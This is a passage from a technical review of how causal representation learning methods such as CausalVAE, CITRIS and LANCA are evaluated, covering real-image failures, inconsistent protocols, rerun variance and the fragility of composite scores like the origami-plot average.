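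**Contrastive CRL** worked fairly well on simulated images and failed on real ones. A random rotation of five independent factors would have an MCC of roughly 0.6, so a score of 0.285 suggests that the codes lost information rather than just mixing it. The graphs were poor even though the researchers kept as many arrows as the true graph has. With that rule, and with reversals counted twice, the published mean and standard deviation are possible only if four runs missed four true arrows and one run missed three.

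Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the real images, which could hide the interventions the method has to detect. That is plausible, but the simulated images also lack some fine detail from the polarizer frames. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would test their explanation.

**Multiview CRL** recovered the colours better than the angles. In the main runs, when it compared images with readings of one angle, it predicted that angle barely better than the factors it should have discarded. With one combination of settings from a wider search, R² averaged 0.38 for each angle over three runs, although the sensors measure the angles almost perfectly. Gamella and colleagues suspect that the image encoder missed the polarizers' faint effects on the images.

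**CITRIS** failed on both kinds of data. Correlation between the factors can't explain the high R² in the last row, because the test images used independent settings. The researchers suggest that a fault in one of the method's many components may have spread to the others, but they did not find the cause. They also left out a model-selection step used in the original work, because it requires the true factor values. They saw no sign in checks during training that this made the result worse.

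Only the contrastive CRL results suggest that real images were the obstacle. The other two methods did about as badly on the simulated data as on the real images, which suggests that they transfer poorly to any new system. Gamella and colleagues attribute this to a dependence on preprocessing, network design and other implementation choices. They first ran each method on synthetic data like that in its original paper, which makes a simple programming error less likely. Tuning alone does not seem to solve the problem, since the average score of contrastive CRL on the tunnel data stayed between 0.18 and 0.36 across 54 combinations of settings.

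Yao and colleagues, whose team includes developers of the multiview method, have come closest to publishing a reply. They cite the tunnel study when warning that R² can mislead if factors are causally related, but don't say which of its results they mean. Their warning applies to part of the multiview evidence. In one test, the method compared images with the current and light readings taken before the second polarizer, so the codes should have held only the colours. Yet the codes from one combination of settings in the search predicted θ₂ with an average R² of 0.64 over three runs. Those readings do not depend on θ₂, so their codes can predict it only through its correlation with the colours, which makes the high score weak evidence of a leak. But correlation can't explain why the method failed to recover an angle that it should have kept, where R² should have been close to 1.

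### The dispute over synthetic experiments

Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that synthetic experiments are essential for causal machine learning. Their strongest reason is that no real dataset contains the true counterfactual for an individual case. Simulation also lets researchers change one assumption at a time and find out when a method fails.

They accept two common criticisms of how researchers use such data. First, researchers usually design experiments to test their own methods, and may unintentionally choose conditions that favour those methods. Second, a simulator can include only what its designers know how to model. Many synthetic experiments also fix the causal graph or use simple mechanisms, and few test what happens when a method's assumptions fail.

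Fitting a simulator to real data does not necessarily solve these problems. Poinsot and colleagues tested RealCause, a program that learns to imitate a real dataset and is then used to benchmark methods for estimating treatment effects. In the published example, its average treatment effect differed from the true value of 4.02 by 0.17. Over 20 random seeds on the same data, the average error was 0.38 and the largest was 1.77. Over 100 versions of the dataset with a fixed seed, the average error was 0.95 and the largest was 9.45. The ranking of estimation methods also changed. These data are tables rather than images, but the result gives reason to distrust conclusions from a single dataset such as Pendulum, which has one graph and one way of drawing the scene.

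Gamella and colleagues also consider synthetic data crucial for developing methods, but they object to relying on it alone, especially when a method's inventors generate the data. They caution that a method that does well in the light tunnel may still fail elsewhere, while failure on such a simple system suggests that the method may struggle with harder ones.

Simulated and real data can also be used in sequence. *CIDER-FM* (2026), which presents a model for estimating causal effects, used the tunnel's simulator to compare seven combinations of observational and interventional data. It then tested the chosen combination, unchanged, on real measurements from the tunnel. Causal representation learning could likewise use simulation to choose a model's settings and keep the real images for the final test.

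## How published studies differ in protocol

Scores that two papers report for the same model on a dataset of the same name may not be comparable. The papers may differ in the information given to the model, the test images, the method of matching codes to factors, and the number of training runs averaged.

### Which scores papers report

Joshi and colleagues searched seven machine learning conferences and one journal for papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis. Of the 62 papers they found, 25 used MCC, 9 used R², 2 used DCI, and none used MIG or T-MEX, so at least 26 used none of these metrics. Some of those reported only how well training had optimised its objective, or showed example outputs. MCC was more common in papers on nonlinear independent component analysis (61%) than in those on causal representation learning (29%).

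The search did not cover CVPR, the computer vision conference that published CausalVAE and CIDiffuser (a 2025 image-editing model). It also missed the data conference that published SCM-VAE (a 2022 model built on CausalVAE's code). The counts therefore mostly describe papers that test a theorem about recovering factors. Papers that build on CausalVAE usually report MIC and TIC, and image-editing papers report counterfactual scores such as effectiveness and FID.

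The split follows a difference in aims. In their survey, Komanduri and colleagues separate causal representation learning, where the causal variables are usually unobserved, from controllable counterfactual generation, where researchers have labels for the variables and train a model to turn them into images. Researchers studying identifiability test whether the codes match hidden factors, while those studying image editing start with the factor values and test whether the edited image is right. If the labels in an image-editing study served as codes, MCC would be 1 before any training. CausalVAE falls between the two because it uses labels to learn its codes.

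Scores from different metrics aren't directly comparable, even when they describe the same codes. Suppose a code equals the square of the pendulum angle, and the angle is uniformly distributed between −45 and 45. The angle determines the code exactly, so the MIC is 1. But the code doesn't show which side the pendulum is on, so its Pearson correlation with the angle is 0, and no probe can predict the angle from it better than by guessing the mean. A MIC of 95% therefore isn't equivalent to an MCC of 0.95, and no formula converts one into the other.

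### Four studies side by side

The table compares CausalVAE with three later models. *CITRIS* (2022) presents the video method that later failed in the light tunnel, and LANCA is Ong and colleagues' model. The last column describes the method in *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which corrects the codes so that they are in the same units as the experimenter's interventions.

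| | CausalVAE (2020) | CITRIS (2022) | LANCA (2025) | Calibration method (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training information besides images | True value of every factor | Order of the frames and the target of each intervention | None, but true factors guide the choice of settings | True factor values, and the values that interventions set |
| Causal graph | Learned, at first from the labels alone | Recovered afterwards from the codes | Learned together with the codes | Learned from observations, then interventions |
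| Main scores | MIC, TIC | R², Spearman correlation, triplet distance | MIG, mutual information, SHD, SID | SHD, precision–recall area, error in predicted effects, pixel MSE |
| Matching | Training ties each code to a label | Learned; baselines use the highest correlation | Hungarian algorithm on mutual information | Training ties each code to a label |
| Test data | 1,000 Pendulum and 2,000 Flow Noise images | Images with independently drawn factors | 1,409 Pendulum and 1,567 Flow Noise images, with added noise | Two test sets per task |
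| Runs | Mean and standard error | 3 seeds | 10 seeds | 8 planned per task, 6 to 8 completed |

The difference in the first row has the largest effect on what a score means. CausalVAE's training objective pulls each code towards the label of its own factor, so a high MIC shows that the model learned to predict labels it was trained on. This ability is useful, but it is not evidence that the model could find the factors by itself.

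It also matters whether the encoder receives the labels during testing, because if it does, it can copy them into the codes and reach a MIC of 1 without using the image. In the equations of Yang and colleagues, the encoder receives both the image and its labels, but their list of network layers has an input the size of the image alone. *FlexCausal* also describes an encoder that receives both.

Labels also affect what graph scores measure. Before the main training, CausalVAE fits its edge weights A to the labels u over ten passes through the data. It minimises the average of ‖u − Aᵀu‖², subject to the graph having no loops, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. This is ordinary causal discovery on measured variables. LANCA has to find the variables first, so its SHD also reflects errors in the codes.

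Other methods replace labels with assumptions. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) uses neither labels nor interventions, but assumes that the factors take only a few values and that each observed variable depends on only some of them. Its procedure recovers the graph only up to Markov equivalence.

*CITRIS* also computes R² differently from most studies. It trains a small network on each group of codes to predict every factor, then reports two averages: the R² for the group's own factor (ideally 1) and the highest R² for any other factor (ideally 0). On rendered images of a teapot, the best version of the model scored 0.98 and 0.01, while SlowVAE, which assumes independent factors, scored 0.65 and 0.20. The test images had independently drawn factors, so correlation between factors could not raise the second number.

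The triplet distance also tests the decoder. The evaluator encodes two images, combines the codes for some factors from one with the remaining codes from the other, and decodes the result. A separately trained network then predicts the factors from the decoded image. The distance is 0 if all its predictions are correct and 1 if they are at chance level. The best version scored 0.04 on the teapot images, close to the network's 0.02 on true images. The test mixes codes without recomputing any effects, so it doesn't measure causal counterfactuals.

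Ding and colleagues' method needs a valid graph to predict an intervention, and they leave queries without one out of the average error. If a model answered 90 of 100 queries with an average error of 1 and would have had an average error of 11 on the other ten, its reported error would be 1, but its error on all 100 would be 2. They state that these averages do not measure overall success and that different models may have answered different queries.

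### One trained model, 24 possible scores

Sadeghi and Abd Almageed tested how much the assignment of codes to factors affects MIC. They trained one β-VAE, without labels, for 100 passes through the Flow Noise dataset. The model has four codes and the dataset has four factors, so there are 24 ways to pair them one to one.

| Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 | Code 4 | Average MIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water height | Ball size | Water flow | Hole | 12.95% |
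| Ball size | Hole | Water height | Water flow | 67.34% |

Both scores come from the same trained network. The 54-point gap between them is wider than most published differences between models. The higher score is within five points of the 72.1% that Yang and colleagues reported for CausalVAE on Flow Noise.

Their own figure for β-VAE on this dataset was 23.6%, close to what an arbitrary assignment of codes to factors would give. The 16 possible pairs of code and factor can be divided into four complete assignments, including the best one, which scores 67.34%. None of the other three can score below 12.95%, so an assignment chosen at random from the four averages at least (67.34 + 3 × 12.95)/4 = 26.5%. The low published baseline may therefore reflect poor matching more than poor codes, although differences in training could also explain it.

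Sadeghi and Abd Almageed conclude that researchers should use supervised or partly supervised baselines, whose codes have a known order. Such baselines are useful for other reasons, but the Hungarian algorithm already resolves the unknown order of unsupervised codes. The experiment is stronger evidence for applying the same matching rule to every model than for using supervised baselines.

A shared evaluation rule can still favour some models. In *CITRIS*, the main model has to learn which codes belong to which factor, while the evaluator assigns each baseline code to the factor it correlates with most. The paper acknowledges that this gives the baselines a considerable advantage. The main model still outperformed the baselines, so the bias strengthens the result.

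### Ten runs of CausalVAE

Sadeghi and Abd Almageed also ran the public CausalVAE code ten times on each synthetic dataset, using Hungarian matching. The table gives the published scores and three summaries of the new runs, in percent.

| Runs included | Pendulum, MIC | Pendulum, TIC | Flow Noise, MIC | Flow Noise, TIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 95.1 ± 2.4 | 81.6 ± 1.9 | 72.1 ± 1.3 | 56.4 ± 1.6 |
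| All ten runs | 69.1 ± 21.7 | 56.0 ± 19.5 | 57.3 ± 26.6 | 47.9 ± 25.4 |
| Highest and lowest dropped | 74.7 ± 6.9 | 60.7 ± 6.6 | 61.1 ± 22.7 | 51.4 ± 21.9 |
| Best five | 81.2 ± 5.9 | 66.9 ± 6.7 | 74.1 ± 1.0 | 64.6 ± 1.2 |

The published ± values are standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of the average and shrink as the number of runs grows. The 21.7 must instead be a standard deviation, which measures the spread between runs, because ten scores between 0 and 100 with an average of 69.1 can't have a standard error above about 15. Dividing 21.7 by √10 gives a standard error of 6.9, which can be compared with the published 2.4.

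On that basis, the Pendulum shortfall of 26 points is about 3.6 standard errors, too large to attribute to an unlucky set of runs. The Flow Noise shortfall of 14.8 points is about 1.7 standard errors, which chance could plausibly explain.

The summaries also reveal something about individual runs. On Pendulum, the ten MIC scores add up to 691 and the middle eight to about 598, so the highest and lowest together make about 93. This has two consequences:

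- The highest score must be at least the best-five average of 81.2, so the lowest was at most about 12. One run failed almost completely.
- MIC can't be negative, so the highest score was at most about 94. None of the ten runs reached the published *average* of 95.1.

Dropping the two extreme runs removes that failure and cuts CausalVAE's spread on Pendulum from 21.7 to 6.9, which makes the model look fairly stable there. On Flow Noise the spread stays at 22.7, so more than one run must have gone badly. The best five Flow Noise runs all scored close to 74 and the other five averaged about 40, so the overall average of 57.3 describes neither group well.

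When only the best five runs are kept, the Flow Noise scores exceed the published ones by 2 points on MIC and 8 on TIC. This shows how much selection could raise the scores, but it doesn't show that the original researchers selected their runs. The Pendulum result remains unexplained, because even the best half of the runs falls 14 points short of the published score. The matching can't be the cause if it maximised MIC, since any other assignment would score the same or lower. Possible causes include the training settings, the grid limits used to compute MIC, and the choice of test images. Yang and colleagues describe a split into training and test images in their appendix, but in the main text they mention training on all the images.

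The same team's comparison of three models reports a MIC of 74.1 for CausalVAE on Pendulum, five points above the team's own ten-run average. Reported scores for this model and dataset therefore include 69.1, 74.1, 74.7, 81.2 and 95.1.

### Different samples of CelebA

For photographs, the problem begins with the choice of training data. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed list four models that use CelebA in different ways.

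| Model | CelebA photographs used |
|---|---|
| CausalVAE | 20,000 |
| SCM-VAE | 20,000, chosen at random |
| CFI-VAE | 30,000, chosen at random |
| CIDiffuser | Nearly all of the more than 200,000 |

CIDiffuser had about ten times as much data as the first two models, so its results could be better even if its method were not. Like SCM-VAE, it receives a causal graph, in its case from background knowledge. Its developers also built three new subsets of CelebA with different attributes and graphs.

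Studies with equal sample sizes may still use different data. Two independent random samples of 20,000 images from a set of 200,000 would share about 2,000. The size of the CausalVAE sample is uncertain because the paper's main text describes CelebA as having 200,000 images, while its appendix gives 20,000. The paper reports using 85% for training, so the training set had either 170,000 images or 17,000.

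The split can also put photographs of the same person in both the training and test sets. CelebA has about 20 photographs of each person. If a researcher draws 20,000 photographs at random and uses 85% for training, roughly four in five test photographs show someone who also appears in the training set. A model could then get attributes such as gender right by recognising the person. Splitting by person instead of by photograph would prevent this and probably lower the scores.

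The released CausalVAE code covers only Pendulum and Flow Noise, so other researchers can't check how its developers prepared CelebA. Ding and colleagues keep their training code, raw data and trained models private. Public code makes failures easier to investigate, though it doesn't guarantee that a method will work elsewhere. Gamella and colleagues chose CITRIS for the light tunnel partly because its code was public and well documented.

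### Baselines with and without labels

A model trained with labels will usually beat one trained without them, whatever else differs. Yang and colleagues' MIC scores for Pendulum suggest that labels matter much more than the causal layer, and their other datasets show the same pattern.

| Dataset | CausalVAE | Conditional VAE, labels but no causal layer | β-VAE, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 95.1 ± 2.4 | 93.8 ± 3.3 | 22.6 ± 4.6 |
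| Flow Noise | 72.1 ± 1.3 | 75.5 ± 2.3 | 23.6 ± 3.2 |
| CelebA, smile graph | 83.7 ± 6.2 | 78.8 ± 10.9 | 22.5 ± 1.2 |
| CelebA, beard graph | 92.3 ± 5.6 | 89.8 ± 6.2 | 22.4 ± 1.9 |

The conditional model beats β-VAE by 52 to 71 points on MIC. Adding the causal layer changes the score by −3.4 to +4.9 points, and none of these four changes is much larger than its standard error. The published MIC results therefore give no clear evidence that the causal layer helps. The later rerun suggests that it does, with CausalVAE 31 points ahead of the conditional model on Pendulum, so the conclusion depends on which runs one trusts. MIC is also a poor test of the layer's main purpose, which is to make an edit to one variable change the variables it affects.

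Ong and colleagues trained CausalVAE both with and without labels, using the same encoder and decoder for every model. On their noisy version of Pendulum, training with labels raised the average mutual information between factors and matched codes from 1.01 to 2.01, but made the learned causal graph worse.

| Graph on noisy Pendulum | SHD | SID |
|---|---|---|
| LANCA | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| CausalVAE without labels | 5.3 | 7.6 |
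| CausalVAE with labels | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Empty graph | 4 | 6 |

The last row is calculated from the four true arrows in Pendulum and the definitions of the two scores, and is not in their paper. It shows that LANCA's graph, though the best of the three models, is on average hardly better than a graph with no arrows, which comparing only the models would not reveal. Ong and colleagues suspect that the noise they added hurt the supervised model. They also used the true factors to choose each model's settings, by MIG for the models that assume independence and by mutual information for the causal ones. So although LANCA trains without labels, its published results depend on them.

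Comparisons also depend on the size of the baseline. In *CITRIS*, one baseline's average triplet distance on the teapot images fell from 0.30 with 9 codes to 0.15 with 32, so testing only the smaller version would have made the paper's own method look better.

Removing one part of a model is often more informative than comparing the model with another. For a simulated row of dominoes, Ding and colleagues report a normalised prediction error of 0.009 for their method, 0.034 for their method without its graph, and 0.124 for CausalVAE. The graph therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the gap between their method and CausalVAE, and the rest must come from other differences between the two.

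### What a paper has to report

For another team to compare its results with a published score, the paper needs to state:

- **Inputs.** Everything the model receives in training and in testing, including labels, intervention targets and the graph, and whether true factor values influenced the choice of settings.
- **Data.** The exact images in each split, any noise or filtering the researchers added, and, for photographs of people, whether anyone appears in both training and test sets.
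- **Metric.** The formula, its direction and scale, and the probe, bins or grid limits.
- **Matching.** The statistic that the matching maximises, the data it uses, and whether every model follows the same rule.
- **Graph.** The rule for keeping an arrow and the cost of a reversed one.
- **Runs.** The score of every run, including failures, and whether ± means a standard deviation or a standard error.
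- **Baselines.** A model with the same labels but no causal part, a null encoder for the codes and an empty graph for the arrows.
- **Code.** Scripts for training and evaluation on every dataset in the results, not just some of them.

Researchers could make results easier to compare across studies by publishing the latent codes and factor values for their test images. For Pendulum, four codes and four factor values for each of 1,000 test images come to 8,000 numbers. With these, anyone could compute MCC, R², DCI and MIC under a single matching rule without retraining the model. Counterfactual scores would also require the edited images and the intended factor values.

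## Combining the results into one score

Even when one team tests every model under the same protocol, different models can score best on different metrics. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed tested β-VAE, the conditional VAE and CausalVAE on Pendulum, and proposed a way to combine the results into a single number. The table gives their measurements, with the best value for each metric in bold.

| Direction | Score | β-VAE | Conditional VAE | CausalVAE |
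|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1 − MAE | 0.986 ± 0.001 | **0.988 ± 0.002** | 0.865 ± 0.009 |
| Disentanglement | IRS | **0.797 ± 0.025** | 0.756 ± 0.027 | 0.709 ± 0.030 |
| Disentanglement | JEMMIG | 0.256 ± 0.031 | 0.193 ± 0.005 | **0.354 ± 0.060** |
| Disentanglement | MIC | 0.413 ± 0.151 | 0.433 ± 0.026 | **0.741 ± 0.084** |
| Disentanglement | TIC | 0.280 ± 0.135 | 0.317 ± 0.027 | **0.604 ± 0.073** |
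| Counterfactual | FID (lower is better) | 15.3 ± 3.4 | **14.6 ± 4.0** | 169.1 ± 14.0 |
| Counterfactual | Inception Score (IS) | 1.214 ± 0.073 | 1.208 ± 0.058 | **2.055 ± 0.222** |
| Counterfactual | KID (lower is better) | 0.0136 ± 0.0031 | **0.0117 ± 0.0021** | 0.1995 ± 0.0227 |

CausalVAE is best on four scores, the conditional VAE on three and β-VAE on one. The best model also varies between metrics in the same category. CausalVAE has the best JEMMIG, MIC and TIC but the worst IRS. It also has the best IS, but its FID and KID are far worse than those of the other two models.

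### From radar plot to plain average

A radar plot has one axis for each score, all starting from the same centre. Joining a model's marks on the axes gives a polygon, and its area could serve as an overall score. This requires every score to run from 0 to 1, with higher values better. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed therefore rescaled FID, IS and KID using the lowest and highest values among the three models, a method called min-max normalisation:

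rescaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

For FID and KID, they subtracted the result from 1. β-VAE's FID, for example, becomes 1 − (15.35 − 14.65)/(169.10 − 14.65) = 0.995.

| Rescaled score | β-VAE | Conditional VAE | CausalVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 0.995 | 1 | 0 |
| IS | 0.006 | 0 | 1 |
| KID | 0.990 | 1 | 0 |

Two neighbouring axes with scores rᵢ and rᵢ₊₁ and an angle θ between them form a triangle of area ½ rᵢ rᵢ₊₁ sin θ. The whole polygon therefore has the area:

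Radar area = ½ sin θ Σ rᵢ rᵢ₊₁

The formula multiplies neighbouring scores, so a high score adds more area next to another high score than next to a low one. With the axes in the order of the first table, the areas are 0.876 for β-VAE, 0.855 for the conditional VAE and 0.556 for CausalVAE. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed show that swapping IRS and TIC changes all three areas, though β-VAE stays first. Other orders can put a different model first. If the axes run IS, reconstruction, IRS, JEMMIG, FID, KID, TIC, MIC, CausalVAE has the largest area (1.03, against 0.93 for β-VAE and 0.90 for the conditional VAE).

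To remove this dependence, they use the origami plot, which Rui Duan and colleagues introduced in 2023 for medical data. It adds an auxiliary axis halfway between each pair of neighbours and marks the same value h on all of them. Each score now has an h on either side, so it contributes two triangles with angle θ/2:

Origami area = Σ 2 × ½ h rᵢ sin(θ/2) = h sin(θ/2) Σ rᵢ

If all N scores were 1, the area would be N h sin(θ/2). Dividing by this maximum gives the normalised score:

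Normalised origami area = (1/N) Σ rᵢ

This is the average of the eight scores. They add up to 4.724 for β-VAE, 4.688 for the conditional VAE and 4.273 for CausalVAE, and dividing by eight gives the published results of 0.590, 0.586 and 0.534. The choice of h, which *OrigamiPlot* (Lu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) calls arbitrary, doesn't affect the result because h cancels out. The polygon's shape still depends on the order of the axes, as *Beyond the Trade-off Curve* (2025) notes in a study of anonymised data, so the plot can be misleading even though its area stays the same.

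### How easily the ranking changes

The published ranking depends on several choices besides the order of the axes. The table shows the average recalculated from the same measurements under different choices.

| Calculation | β-VAE | Conditional VAE | CausalVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight scores | **0.590** | 0.586 | 0.534 |
| Without KID | 0.533 | 0.527 | **0.610** |
| Without KID and TIC | 0.576 | 0.562 | **0.611** |
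| Without IS | **0.674** | 0.670 | 0.468 |
| All eight scores, CausalVAE not in the comparison | 0.466 | **0.586** | – |

KID measures much the same thing as FID, from the same image features, so this kind of realism counts twice. Without KID, the seven remaining scores sum to 3.734, 3.688 and 4.273, which puts CausalVAE first. Its sum doesn't change because its rescaled KID was 0. Halving KID's weight is also enough to put CausalVAE ahead. MIC and TIC are near-duplicates too, and both favour CausalVAE, but it stays first when TIC is left out along with KID.

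The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indices that rank countries, warns about this kind of double counting. It also cautions against removing scores just because they are correlated, since they may measure different things, but FID and KID largely measure the same thing.

Leaving out IS has the opposite effect, because CausalVAE loses a full point and the other two models lose almost nothing. A high IS on Pendulum may reflect defects, which is a good reason to leave it out. If we drop KID, TIC and IS together, β-VAE leads again with 0.689, against 0.674 and 0.534. CausalVAE's lead in the previous test therefore depends on its IS, which its defects probably raise.

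**The other models in the comparison.** Removing CausalVAE reverses the order of the two models that remain. With only two models, min-max normalisation gives one of them 1 and the other 0 on each rescaled score, however small the difference. β-VAE's rescaled FID falls from 0.995 to 0 and its KID from 0.990 to 0, while its IS rises from 0.006 to 1:

β-VAE: (2.732 + 0 + 1 + 0)/8 = 0.466

Conditional VAE: (2.688 + 1 + 0 + 1)/8 = 0.586

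Here 2.732 and 2.688 are the sums of the five scores that need no rescaling. Neither model has changed, but an FID difference of 0.7 now counts for a full point, even though it is well within the reported spread of either model.

Adding a bad model can have an equally large effect. Suppose a fourth model has an FID of 1,000, a KID of 1 and the same IS as the conditional VAE. CausalVAE no longer has the worst FID and KID, so its rescaled scores on them rise from 0 to 0.84 and 0.81. Its average becomes 0.741, far above β-VAE's 0.592.

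Decision theorists call such changes rank reversals. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) traces their systematic study to Belton and Gear, who showed that adding an option worse than the existing ones can change their order. It also notes reports of similar reversals in simple additive weighting, the family of methods that includes the origami average.

**Variation between runs.** β-VAE's average is only 0.0045 higher than the conditional VAE's. Changing β-VAE's MIC by the reported ±0.151 would move its average by 0.019, about four times that difference. The data therefore don't support any ranking of these two models, and the averages need error bars. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* recommends publishing confidence intervals for both scores and ranks.

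### What the eight scores leave out

Four of the eight scores measure disentanglement, three measure realism and one measures reconstruction, so weighting the scores equally gives disentanglement half of the total weight. Weighting the three properties equally instead would give averages of 0.696, 0.693 and 0.600. The order would stay the same, but CausalVAE would fall further behind.

No score measures causal discovery, the only task that CausalVAE attempts and the other two models don't. If we added recall, the share of true arrows found, as a ninth score and gave the two models without a graph a 0, CausalVAE would take first place by finding just two of Pendulum's four arrows, with (4.273 + 0.5)/9 = 0.530 against β-VAE's 4.724/9 = 0.525. Recall alone would be a poor choice, since a graph with every possible arrow has perfect recall, but the calculation shows that leaving out causal discovery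 can change which model ranks first.

The three scores under the counterfactual heading measure how realistic the generated images are, not whether they show the correct counterfactual. Pendulum has a simulator that can produce the true counterfactual images, so Sadeghi and Abd Almageed could have included the error against those images in the average.

Averaging also conflicts with their argument for balanced performance. They compare the directions of evaluation to the tyres of a car, which can't run properly if one is flat. But a model that scored 0 on reconstruction and a perfect 1 on the other seven would average 0.875, far above all three real models.

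### The case for a single score

A single score lets readers compare models at a glance, whereas the table of eight scores gives no obvious winner. The OECD handbook lists ease of interpretation among the main benefits of composite indicators, along with their usefulness in summarising complex matters for decision-makers.

A standard composite score could also discourage selective reporting. Many studies evaluate only some of the four directions, and researchers who had to report every component couldn't quietly omit a weak score. This would require a fixed list of scores covering all four directions, which the current proposal lacks. Researchers could get the same benefit by agreeing to publish every score on such a list without averaging them.

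The OECD considers composite scores acceptable without an objective way to set their weights, as long as the process is transparent. Its handbook recommends removing components and trying other weights, normalisation and aggregation methods to see how the result changes. The Pendulum average fails the first of these tests, because removing one score can change the winner.

### Other ways to compare models

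**A profile of scores** keeps the directions separate and reports the spread of each score. An evaluator can still call one model better than another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. None of the three Pendulum models is better than another by this test. Even the conditional VAE and β-VAE split the scores five to three. The profile does support the narrower conclusion that CausalVAE's codes are more strongly related to their matched factors but its images are much worse.

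**Ranks** avoid the need to put different units on one scale, and Lu and colleagues suggest converting values to ranks or percentiles when their units differ. The average rank across the eight scores is 1.88 for the conditional VAE, 2.00 for CausalVAE and 2.13 for β-VAE, so β-VAE comes last even though it comes first by origami area.

Adding another model can also change the average ranks of the existing ones. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Arrow* on a benchmark that scores language models on accuracy, running time and output length in 57 subjects. In one subject, adding a model with lower accuracy than the other 15 reversed the order of two of them. The researchers found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

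Majority voting, in which one model beats another if it wins on more scores, doesn't have this problem, but it can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 subjects. They also identify conditions that rule out cycles. One is that the models can be arranged in a line so that each score peaks at one model and falls steadily on either side of it. With three models, this requires that at least one of them never comes last. On Pendulum, every model comes last on at least two scores, so the condition fails. The vote there produces neither a cycle nor a clear winner. The conditional VAE beats β-VAE by five to three, and CausalVAE ties with both at four to four.

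**Fixed reference values** stop a model's score from depending on the other models in the comparison. *PEJWAK* (2026), which presents a method for ranking options on several criteria, proves this for its own scores when the weights, directions and bounds are set in advance. The Human Development Index, which compares countries on health, education and income, also uses fixed values. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set the bounds for life expectancy at 20 and 85 years, whichever countries are compared.

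Fixed bounds still have to be chosen well, because they affect how much each metric counts towards the combined score. With IS left out and the best FID and KID set to 0, CausalVAE comes last if the worst values are set to 200 and 0.2 (0.490, against 0.655 for β-VAE), but first if they are set to 1,000 and 1 (0.701, against 0.672). For Pendulum, a sensible best value would be the score of one set of real images against another of the same size, and a sensible worst value would be the score of a simple baseline, such as a decoder that always outputs the average image.

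**A geometric mean** multiplies N scores and takes the Nth root, so a very low score pulls down the whole result, and a single 0 makes it 0. UNDP uses it to combine the three dimensions of its index. Benin's values of 0.628, 0.396 and 0.550 give 0.515, compared with an ordinary average of 0.525. The geometric mean doesn't work with min-max normalisation, which gives the worst model on each metric a 0. On Pendulum, the conditional VAE and CausalVAE would both score 0, and β-VAE would rank first with 0.33 only because it is never the worst on FID, IS or KID.

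**Minimum thresholds** prevent a strong result in one area from making up for a failure in another. They are most useful when the evaluator can justify the value. For example, they could require a reconstruction error below 0.013, the effect of moving the shadow in the earlier greyscale example. That would rule out CausalVAE and, narrowly, β-VAE at 0.0137. The conditional VAE would pass at 0.0119, but it might then fail a threshold for disentanglement. It is quite possible that no model would pass every threshold, which an average would not show.

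**A score tied to the intended use** makes the value judgment explicit. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) proposes to rank systems by their users' preferences, and the weighted version of the origami plot would allow this. But weights can only balance scores that have been measured. Someone who wants to edit Pendulum images needs the error against the simulator's counterfactuals, which no weighting of the eight scores can provide. Someone who wants to estimate a causal effect needs to know how much the codes bias that estimate, and may not need a decoder.
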